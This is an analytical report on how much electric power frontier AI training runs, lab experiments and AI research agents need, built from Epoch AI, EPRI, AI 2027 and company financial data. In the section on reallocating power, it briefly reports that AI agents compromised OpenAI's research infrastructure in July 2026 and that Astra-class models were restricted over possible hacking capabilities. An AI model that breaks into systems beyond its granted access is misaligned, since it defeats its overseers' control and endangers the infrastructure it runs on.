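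Power figures for past runs often come from a simpler formula. For its database of models, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their TDP, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by an average PUE, which it sets at 1.08 for 2025. For the 146,000 H100s, this gives 201 MW of facility power, a fifth less than the 255 MW above. The simpler formula leaves out computing equipment outside the servers and the extra cooling a site needs on hot days. These omissions hardly affect growth rates, but the higher figure is better for sizing a site for a new run.

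### Why power grows more slowly than computation

Grok 3 took about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released two years earlier. By EPRI's figures, though, its cluster needed only seven times the power, 150 MW compared with 22 MW. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, so a 120-day run for Grok 3 would account for a factor of about 1.3 in the gap between computation and power. The remaining factor of 2.3 came from getting more useful computation out of each watt.

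EPRI expresses this as a relation between growth rates:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth).

Training compute grows 4-fold a year, run duration 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, so the power a run needs grows 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold a year. The measured growth for the largest runs since 2018 is 2.2-fold a year.

More recent figures imply slightly faster growth in power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI also found, from 38 models, that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year over the same period. If efficiency also grows 1.4-fold a year, power grows 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) = 2.6-fold a year.

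The efficiency figure is the least certain of the three. The 40% a year comes from only nine widely used AI chips, and a broader set of 47 chips gives 26%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured whole clusters, including their cooling, and found 34%. IT-level efficiency rose by 76% in about two years from the H100 to the GB200, or 33% a year, which is consistent with the cluster figure.

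EPRI's high estimate of efficiency growth, 52% a year, assumes that developers double their efficiency within five years by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Its low estimate, 33%, leaves out this gain. Most leading runs seem to have made the move already, so further gains will have to come mainly from the chips, unless developers can train with numbers shorter than 8 bits.

Training runs need more power mostly because they use more chips. According to Epoch AI, the power each chip draws has risen only a few percent a year over the long run. But it rose 44% in the latest step, from the H100 to the GB200, so counting chips now understates the growth in power.

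### How long a run can last

Durations cannot keep growing 1.4-fold a year. A developer that starts a run now is tied to today's chips and methods, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones and finish on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year, and that better algorithms make each FLOP go 3 times as far. Together, they make a day of training worth 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. A run of L years that must end on a fixed date is then worth L ÷ 4.05ᴸ, which is greatest when

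L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years = 8.6 months.

This is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes that a developer cannot upgrade partway through a run, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips with some engineering effort.

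Faster progress in algorithms makes the best training run shorter. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the limit on run length would be 5.7 months, and a run of that length would need 50% more power to perform the same number of FLOP as a run at the 3-fold limit.

When training runs stop getting longer, either power has to grow faster or compute has to grow more slowly. If efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, sustaining 5-fold annual growth in compute would take 3.6-fold annual growth in power. Power at single sites is not growing that fast. The computing capacity of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year. If run durations also grew 1.4-fold a year, the compute of a run filling that site could grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the actual trend. Without longer runs, it could grow only 3.3-fold, and a developer that wanted more would have to combine sites.

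The supply of chips is a broader limit. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run keeps growing 5-fold a year, its share of new chips will double every year. The largest runs still use a small part of the world's chips, so this can continue for a while, but long extrapolations are doubtful.

### Forecasts of training power

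Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made an early forecast of training costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, they expected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. At a rental price of $1.50 per H100e-hour, $1 billion pays for 278,000 H100e for 100 days, or 230 MW of GB200s. But they also found that using rental prices gave costs about twice as high as their own method, so the run they forecast might need 460 MW. Each of the five largest sites now has more than that. Epoch AI currently estimates that costs have grown faster than the paper found, at 3.5-fold a year.

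Pilz and colleagues extended a trend in power directly. In data on 500 AI supercomputers, meaning clusters of AI chips on one campus, they found that the power of the ten leading clusters had doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Starting from the 300 MW of Colossus 1 in March 2025, they projected that the largest supercomputer would need 9 GW in June 2030, with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. Their data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

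EPRI forecast the power of the largest single run by drawing many random combinations of growth rates. Compute grew 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year, efficiency by 33–52% and duration by 10–20%. In the middle 80% of the results, power grew 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The trend for leading models stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, and five years of growth gives

80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW and 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW,

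hence EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030. The starting point has a large effect. From Grok 3's 150 MW, the same growth rates would give 8 to 31 GW.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gives higher near-term figures of 2 GW for a single run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Anthropic expects a handful of companies to do runs of that size, bringing the total for frontier training in the United States to 20 to 25 GW in 2028. The document cites outside experts and Anthropic's own projections but does not show a calculation. The forecast assumes that the country removes obstacles such as slow permits and grid connections. The document argues for removing them, so Anthropic had a reason to present a large need.

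The table compares these forecasts with the largest sites built or under construction. All figures are for facility power, although Anthropic does not say explicitly whether its figures include cooling. EPRI's figures for 2027 come from applying its growth rates to the 80 MW starting point.

| Year | Pilz and colleagues, largest site in June | EPRI, largest run at start of year | Anthropic, one run | Largest site |
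|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 GW | 0.4–0.7 GW | 2 GW | 1.5–1.7 GW (Colossus 2, already built) |
| 2028 | 2 GW | 0.9–2.0 GW | 5 GW | 2.7 GW (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) |
| 2030 | 9 GW | 4–16 GW | – | – |

Sites have so far grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. They expected the first site to reach 1 GW in June 2027, but New Carlisle had about 1.09 GW of facility power in March 2026. For the largest site to reach 9 GW in mid-2030, the maximum now has to grow only about 1.6-fold a year. Most of that growth would have to come late, because Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, will have only 2.263 GW of IT power when Microsoft completes it in 2028.

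A site's power is only an upper limit on the power of a run there. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. This somewhat exaggerates the gap because they rated each cluster at its fastest number format. Grok 3 also seems to have used nearly all of Colossus 1 as it existed at the time. But companies share some large sites. Colossus 2 now has a fourth user, the AI developer Reflection, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

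EPRI's forecast is harder to check because developers rarely disclose how much power their latest runs use. If training compute has grown 5-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing it in 100 days on GB200s, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, would take about 600 MW of IT power and 720 MW of facility power, at the top of EPRI's range. Any of the five largest sites could supply that much. Stargate Abilene, with about a million H100 equivalents, could do 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 14 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

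Anthropic's 2 GW run in 2027 could fit at a single site only if it used all of the site's power. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have 1,531 MW of IT power that year, or 1.8 to 2.1 GW of facility power. A 5 GW run in 2028 would almost certainly have to use several sites. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so construction of a single 5 GW site would have to be under way by now, and the largest known project is about half that size. EPRI lists an earlier Anthropic forecast of a 5 GW cluster spread over several sites, but in 2027 rather than 2028.

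### A national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the US government could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They weren't predicting such a project. The run would use 27 million H100 equivalents, which can do 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization.

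Their power estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. With their PUE of 1.1, 27 million H100s would need

27 × 10⁶ × 1,275 W × 1.1 = 37.9 GW.

Two years of the 40% efficiency gains they assume would reduce this to about 19 GW. They also list 40% utilization as an assumption behind the power figure, and multiplying by that gives 7.7 GW, close to their 7.4 GW. But a chip at 40% utilization can still use most of its rated power, so the project would need a capacity closer to 19 GW than to 7.4 GW.

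Even the lower figure is more than four times the facility power of the largest site today. Colossus 2 has about 5% of the 27 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the most H100e of any site at the start of 2028, at 3.7 million, would have 14%. Berg and Ho assumed the whole run would take place at one location because that is the hardest case for the power supply.

### Runs that span several sites

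To train one model at several sites, a developer divides the work between them and frequently combines the results, so that every site continues from the same version of the model. According to EPRI, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 this way, using data centers in more than one metropolitan area. Google has also reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart for training. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. In principle, network delays are short enough for sites thousands of miles apart to train a model together, but this requires a lot of fiber-optic cable, and longer delays make training less efficient.

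The power of a multi-site run is the sum of what it uses at each site, and no single grid connection has to carry all of it. The run is then limited by the company's total capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e across all its sites, while the largest site Epoch AI lists for it, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, had 370,000. A run using every site could have been nearly five times as large as one at Atlanta, but OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and doing other research.

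Spreading a run across sites can increase the total power it needs. If delays between sites lowered utilization from 40% to 35%, the example run would need 243 MW instead of 213 MW. The distance between sites also determines which power limits the developer avoids. Sites on the same utility's network have separate grid connections but share a local power supply, while sites in different regions share neither.

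Multi-site runs also make it harder to infer anything about training from a site's size. Companies may build sites larger than any planned run to keep their options open, and they use the chips for other work when a run ends. EPRI gives the example of New Carlisle, which is meant to be able to support a single massive run, though Amazon may use it to train smaller models or serve customers instead.

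### Reinforcement learning

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token applies to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of mostly human-written data. Pretraining used to take most of the compute in a training run. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. They use it especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

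The figure of 6 FLOP doesn't include the inference needed to produce the attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated. If a model generates ten tokens for every one it is trained on, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 FLOP per parameter for each training token, more than four times what an estimate based on training tokens alone would give. Published totals also need checking, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) separately from the main training compute.

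Utilization also tends to be lower when a model generates text, because the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. At 20% utilization instead of 40%, the example run would need 425 MW.

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts need to exchange data less often than chips in pretraining, so a developer can place them at other sites or use chips that normally serve customers when demand is low. EPRI notes that reinforcement learning's different hardware needs could make distributed training easier. The run's power use then varies with the share of the company's chips it is using, so an analyst needs both the average over the run and the peak.

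Reinforcement learning probably won't reduce the total power that training needs. EPRI expected training compute to keep growing because reasoning models also improve with more training. It cited a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and might need millions of chips for it. A million GB200s need 2.1 GW of IT power.

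## Measuring how much of a lab's compute goes to experiments

A final training run uses only a small part of the compute that a lab spends on developing a model. Researchers also test ideas on small models and train the same model many times with different settings, such as how strongly it adjusts to each batch of data, to see which work best. They often do "derisking" runs to prepare for the final run, and some large runs fail. Together, 200 experiments that each use 1% of the final run's compute use twice as much compute as the final run.

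Outsiders can't count a lab's experiments, so they have to work down from its total capacity:

experiment power = lab capacity × R&D share × experiment share of R&D.

The R&D (research and development) share is the fraction of a lab's compute that does not serve customers. The experiment share is the fraction of R&D compute that does not go to final training runs. If a lab has 1,000 MW and uses 60% of it for R&D, and 80% of that for experiments, its experiments use 480 MW. Labs rarely publish either share, and their spending on compute is the best evidence for both.

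### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI has made the most detailed breakdown of a lab's compute spending, for OpenAI in 2024. It relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year. According to the reports, OpenAI's expenses were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a larger cost, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. R&D, meaning training and research together, then comes to $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 74%. Assuming three years would raise the share only to 77%.

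The documents included projections for the last three months of 2024, but audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 are consistent with them. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which first reported the accounts, gives $7.81 billion for R&D in 2024 and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, the cost of providing the product. Both are higher than the compute figures, as expected, because they also include other expenses such as salaries.

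The $3 billion for training is not the cost of the final runs, because nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research. Epoch AI estimated the final runs separately, for models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI's ranges for it are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With the geometric middle of each range, the run cost

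63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $391 million.

The other models, which include GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, add about $55 million. This estimate assumes the midpoints of Epoch AI's FLOP ranges, 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. It brings the total for all final runs to about $450 million, or 9% of R&D compute spending. If every input were at the upper end of its range, the total would be $1.5 billion, or 30%. Epoch AI gives each input only a 10% chance of exceeding its upper end, so a 30% share is very unlikely.

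Calculating GPT-4.5's share of compute from power instead of cost gives a similar result. Its 63,000 H100s needed 92 MW of IT power for 122 days, an average of 31 MW over the year. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 GW in 2024, so it had perhaps 400 MW on average. GPT-4.5 took about 8% of that, compared with 6% of all compute when calculated from cost. Both calculations use the same chip count and duration, but the one from power does not depend on rental prices.

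The remaining 91% of R&D compute is an upper limit on the share that went to experiments, because it also includes failed runs, models that OpenAI never released, data generation, and any final runs for models that came out after March 2025.

### Evidence from 2025

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 include its payments to Microsoft, its main cloud provider. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, gives a total of $17.2 billion, with $10.59 billion under R&D, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $527 million under sales and marketing. R&D makes up 64% of the total excluding sales and marketing.

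Payments to Microsoft are an imperfect stand-in for compute. OpenAI also rents computers from other companies, and the $17.2 billion is more than the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on all cloud computing that year, so some of the money probably paid for something else. If the $6.05 billion includes Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales, the true R&D share was higher than 64%. The share was probably not much lower than 64%. TechSpot puts OpenAI's entire cost of revenue in 2025 at $7.5 billion. Even if all of that had gone to compute, and OpenAI had bought research compute only from Microsoft, the R&D share would have been 59%.

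Epoch AI has also collected figures for three other developers. The table adds them to the two estimates for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | R&D share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 10,590 | 6,050 | 64% | Payments to Microsoft in leaked accounts |
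| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% | Press report of company projections |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% | Share-sale filing |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% | Share-sale filing |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts before they sold shares in January 2026. They are also the least useful for judging a large American lab, because each company had well under $100 million in revenue over the period and so had few customers to serve.

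Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative. The $4.1 billion is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion for the cost of serving customers. That cost usually includes more than compute, so R&D's share of compute spending may have been a little over 60%. Applying 60% to Epoch AI's central estimate of 1,377 MW for Anthropic at the end of 2025 gives about 830 MW for R&D.

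Anthropic's 2026 filing for its own share sale gives better totals but doesn't split them between inference and R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. If inference still cost 60% of revenue, it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the total compute and infrastructure expense. Inference costs must therefore have fallen a lot relative to revenue, but it is unclear by how much. The R&D share was 64% if inference cost 20% of revenue, and 27% if it cost 40%. The 2025 shares may therefore be well out of date for Anthropic.

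### How the AI 2027 forecast compares

AI 2027, a forecast published in April 2025, includes a table of how a leading AI company, modeled on OpenAI, might divide its compute. The forecast labels these shares a best guess. The table's last column describes a scenario in which AI agents have taken over much of the research.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
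| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
| Running AI agents for research | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

AI 2027's estimate of the share of compute used to serve customers was reasonably close. OpenAI spent 26% of its compute budget on inference in 2024, and about 36% in 2025 if the Microsoft payments are a good guide. AI 2027 forecast that this share would fall. So far it seems to have risen, although the two OpenAI figures come from different kinds of evidence.

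The division within R&D looks much less accurate. AI 2027 assigned 40% of all compute in 2024 to training runs, while the final runs in Epoch AI's breakdown took about 7%. Part of the gap may come from failed and unreleased models, which AI 2027 could count as training runs. But AI 2027's own examples also add up to less than 40%. They are 100,000 H100s for four months of pretraining and another 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning, or 650,000 chip-months. AI 2027 assumed that OpenAI had an average of 250,000 H100s, or 3 million chip-months over the year, so the examples used about 22% of its compute.

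The 4% for experiments is probably far too low. If AI 2027 was right that synthetic data and research agents together took 21%, subtracting that and the 7% for final runs from OpenAI's 74% for R&D leaves 46% of all compute. For experiments to have taken only 4%, failed and unreleased runs would have had to take the other 42%, six times the 7% for final runs. The 35% that AI 2027 expected experiments to reach in late 2027 may therefore be close to the share they already took at OpenAI in 2024.

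### OpenAI's experiments at the end of 2025

OpenAI had disclosed capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, most likely IT power. With an R&D share of 64% and an experiment share of 90%,

1.9 GW × 0.64 × 0.9 = 1.09 GW.

Applying the same shares to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e gives 1.0 million H100e. The site or sites running this work would need 1.3 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. IT power would be 0.8 GW with the lowest shares above (59% and 70%) and 1.3 GW with the highest (74% and 91%).

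These figures cover all R&D except final training runs. If synthetic data took 20% of OpenAI's compute, as AI 2027 guessed, it used 380 MW, which leaves about 0.7 GW for the rest of this R&D. AI 2027 also put experiments at 5% of compute in 2025, which would be only 95 MW. An estimate of experiment power should therefore state what it counts as experiments, because that definition can change the result more than any error in the compute shares.

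The 90% is also a 2024 figure, and OpenAI may have used a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs in 2025. At MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending, which gives some support for a high figure. OpenAI tripled its power capacity during 2025, so its chip use in December could differ from the average for the year.

R&D's share of a lab's compute spending equals its share of power only if the lab pays the same price per watt for R&D as for inference. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill, and paid significantly more for it than for comparable compute under multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost twice as much per watt, it would account for only a third of the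 power. If Anthropic used all of the short-term compute to serve customers and the rest for R&D, R&D would then have 50% of the spending but 67% of the power.

### Why power does not belong to one project

These shares can change within days as a lab moves chips between projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has unusually detailed data on one such move.

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for one class of models, called Astra, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further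 59.2%. Other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

These percentages are enough to work out how OpenAI had divided the chips beforehand. If Astra had A chips and the other models had B, then

0.85 × 0.592 × A = 0.172 × B, so B = 2.9 × A.

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the chips. If the chips all need the same power, out of every 100 MW in use before August 7, Astra used 25.5 MW and the other models used 74.5 MW. A week later, Astra used 10.4 MW and the others used 87.3 MW. The total had fallen by only about 2%, to 97.7 MW.

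Astra used more than twice as much power in the first week of August as in the second, but the power that OpenAI needed hardly changed. Stopping a project frees less power than the project was using if other work is waiting for chips. OpenAI similarly concludes that compute under new restrictions will tend to be put to other uses. However, its data covers only reinforcement learning over a short and unusual period, and Astra's allocation had already fallen in July. Other work also cannot always fill the gap. The July shutdown affected a service that many projects relied on, and total reinforcement learning compute fell.

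It is best to report both a single project's peak power and its average over a stated period. GPT-4.5's final run peaked at 92 MW and averaged 31 MW over the year. Peaks from different projects should be added together only if they occur at the same time. Two projects that each need 300 MW, one in spring and one in autumn, can share the same 300 MW.

### Compute per researcher

Dividing experiment power by the number of researchers makes labs of different sizes easier to compare. The table divides OpenAI's 1.09 GW and 1.0 million H100e by three possible headcounts. The last column shows how many standard 72-chip GB200 racks would provide each researcher's share.

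| Researchers | IT power per researcher (kW) | H100e per researcher | GB200 racks per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 545 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 273 | 250 | 1.4 |

Five hundred H100s at 40% utilization do 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year with 16-bit numbers. Two researchers who each had that much compute could pool it for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute. The amount each researcher uses varies widely around the average. If a tenth of the researchers used half of the experiment compute, each of them would use nine times as much as each of the others.

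The headcount depends on who counts as a researcher. In its September disclosure, OpenAI generally uses the word for anyone in its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If only half of 2,000 researchers run experiments, the compute per person running them is 1,000 H100e rather than 500.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per "active experimenter", which rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI found that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. Its computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so compute per researcher must have risen that year unless the research staff grew just as fast. The increase in experiments could therefore reflect more chips as well as better tools.

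A count of experiments is also hard to convert into power, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each one used. Running twice as many experiments per person would have taken three times as much compute per person if the average experiment had grown by half, but no extra compute or power if the average experiment had shrunk by half.

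## Estimating the power needed to run AI researchers

The coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use need chips beyond those used for the experiments they help to run. An estimate of the power the agents use can start from the text they generate, from what a lab spends on them, or from a guess at how much computation a human brain does. The estimate based on text is much lower than the one based on spending, and the estimate based on the brain is by far the highest.

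### Counting tokens

An agent works by generating tokens, so

power = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip × watts per chip.

The hard part is the number of tokens per second per chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates it for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 GB200s can generate about 400,000 output tokens per second, or 5,556 per chip. Suppose 10,000 agents each generate 35 tokens per second, which is roughly the slowest speed that users accept. They need

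10,000 × 35 ÷ 5,556 × 2,090 W = 132 kW,

or less than one rack. Real agents need a lot more than this, mainly because they work with much longer inputs.

To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB at half a byte each, and the rack can read 576 TB per second, so one pass through the model takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. A rack that served a single agent could generate at most 1,150 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. But the same pass can produce a token for each of many agents, a group that engineers call a batch.

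Each agent in the batch adds some reading of its own. The chips store a record of the agent's context (all the text it is working with) in the KV cache, and they read that record again for every new token. At 8,500 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6's record takes up 0.278 GB. With 869 agents in the batch, one pass reads

500 GB + 869 × 0.278 GB = 742 GB,

which takes 1.29 milliseconds. The rack now generates 675,000 tokens per second, nearly 600 times as many as before, and each agent still gets two-thirds of the speed it would have alone.

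Beyond about 870 agents, the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit, because they also have to process the input of each new request. Adding agents then slows each one down without raising their total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches this point at 130 agents.

Actual systems fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, and that delays add 5 milliseconds per token. Most providers probably recover some of the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The figure of 400,000 tokens per second includes both these losses and the gain from speculative decoding.

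Epoch AI also estimated what all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that existed at the end of 2025 could generate. Those chips need 7.3 GW of IT power, which is the basis for the power per agent in the table.

| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second per chip | IT power per agent at 35 tokens per second (W) | IT power for 10,000 agents (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
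| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 43 | 0.43 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 510 | 5.1 |

Coding agents have contexts like those in the bottom row. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the median request in its DeepSeek tests had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. For the recorded sessions, SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

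The bottom row still overstates the power, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. Most of an agent's input repeats its previous request, and the chips can reuse the stored record. In SemiAnalysis's sample session, the last request has 236,500 tokens of input, but the chips have to process only 1,600 of them.

Records can be reused only if they fit in memory. When Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on a B300 server, 91% of the input was already in the server's fastest memory. On a B200 server, whose chips have two-thirds as much of that memory, the figure was only 73%, even with about half as many sessions.

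### Measuring agents directly

A benchmark can skip most of these steps by counting how many agents a system can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one that replays coding sessions with an average input of 27,000 tokens. It adds agents until more than a quarter of the requests fall below a target speed, or responses take too long to start. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a target of 30 tokens per second. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, could serve 1.4.

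Nvidia also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, or 16 W per agent. This is too low for planning a data center, because Artificial Analysis measures only the power of the AI chip and its memory. With the GB300's full IT power, each agent needs

2,216 W ÷ 57.5 = 39 W,

and a megawatt of IT power supports 26,000 agents. That is close to the 43 W in the table for a similar context length, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than Kimi K2.6. Reuse of stored context probably helps, as do the pauses of about a second while an agent waits for a tool.

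If the H200 needs as much IT power as the H100, an agent on H200s takes about 1,040 W, 27 times as much as on GB300s. Some of that gap comes from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But the gap is large enough that a lab with many older chips can't apply the GB300's figures to its whole fleet.

For more recent results from the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* makes total throughput the main result. This total includes input tokens, even those the system reads from its stored records, so dividing it by an agent's output speed would greatly overestimate the number of agents per megawatt.

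The leading American models are probably also more expensive to run than these Chinese ones. GPT-5.5's price per output token was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept half of its price as gross margin and that Kimi K2.6 was priced close to cost, so GPT-5.5 would cost about 3.75 times as much to run. Multiplying 39 W and 510 W by 3.75 gives roughly 150 W to 1.9 kW per agent on fully loaded Blackwell chips.

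### How AI 2027 got a million copies

A lab can also run fewer agents at higher speed. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast a model can generate tokens at each cost per token, given the limits of arithmetic, memory and networks. AI 2027 used a simpler version of this trade-off to forecast that a leading company could run about a million AI researchers at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6% of its compute.

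The calculation assumes a future chip as large as 60 H100s, with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB of that memory, and AI 2027 sets aside another 1.8 TB, which leaves 11 TB for the agents' contexts. A context of 20,000 tokens takes up 25 GB, so the chip can hold

11 TB ÷ 25 GB = 440 copies.

Each pass reads the parameters and all the contexts, 16 TB in total, so each copy runs at 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second. A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies. At the other extreme, ten chips could serve a batch of only ten copies, each running at 1,350 tokens per second, but a thousand chips would then support only 1,000 copies. Running copies 30 times as fast reduces their number by a factor of 440, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

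AI 2027's assumptions fall between these extremes. For the last quarter of 2027, it assumed 10,000 of the chips and a model that better algorithms had shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. Its table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second. AI 2027 treats 500 words per second as 50 times human speed, so 430 tokens per second is about 43 times human speed if each token counts as a word. The million copies at 50 times human speed in its headline would therefore do about twice as much thinking as the copies in the table.

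AI 2027 forecast that the company would use about 10 GW in total. Six percent of that is 600 MW, or 1 kW for each of the 600,000 copies. The copies might need more power than this, because AI 2027 assumes only 1,000 W of data center power per H100, and an H100 needs 1,453 W of IT power by Epoch AI's figures.

AI 2027's forecast works out to 2.3 W for each token per second. DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s needs about 1.3 W, so chips that labs already own use less energy per token than AI 2027 assumed for late 2027. But DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, and AI 2027 assumed a model that takes as much compute per token as one that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters.

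### Working back from spending

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of coding agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If an H100e costs $2 an hour, $600 a day pays for

$600 ÷ 24 hours ÷ $2 = 12.5 H100e

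running continuously, and $7,000 pays for 146. On H100s, they need 18 kW and 212 kW of IT power. On GB200s, which need 826 W per H100e, they need 10 kW and 120 kW. If the agents did all their work in an eight-hour day, they would need three times as many chips during those hours.

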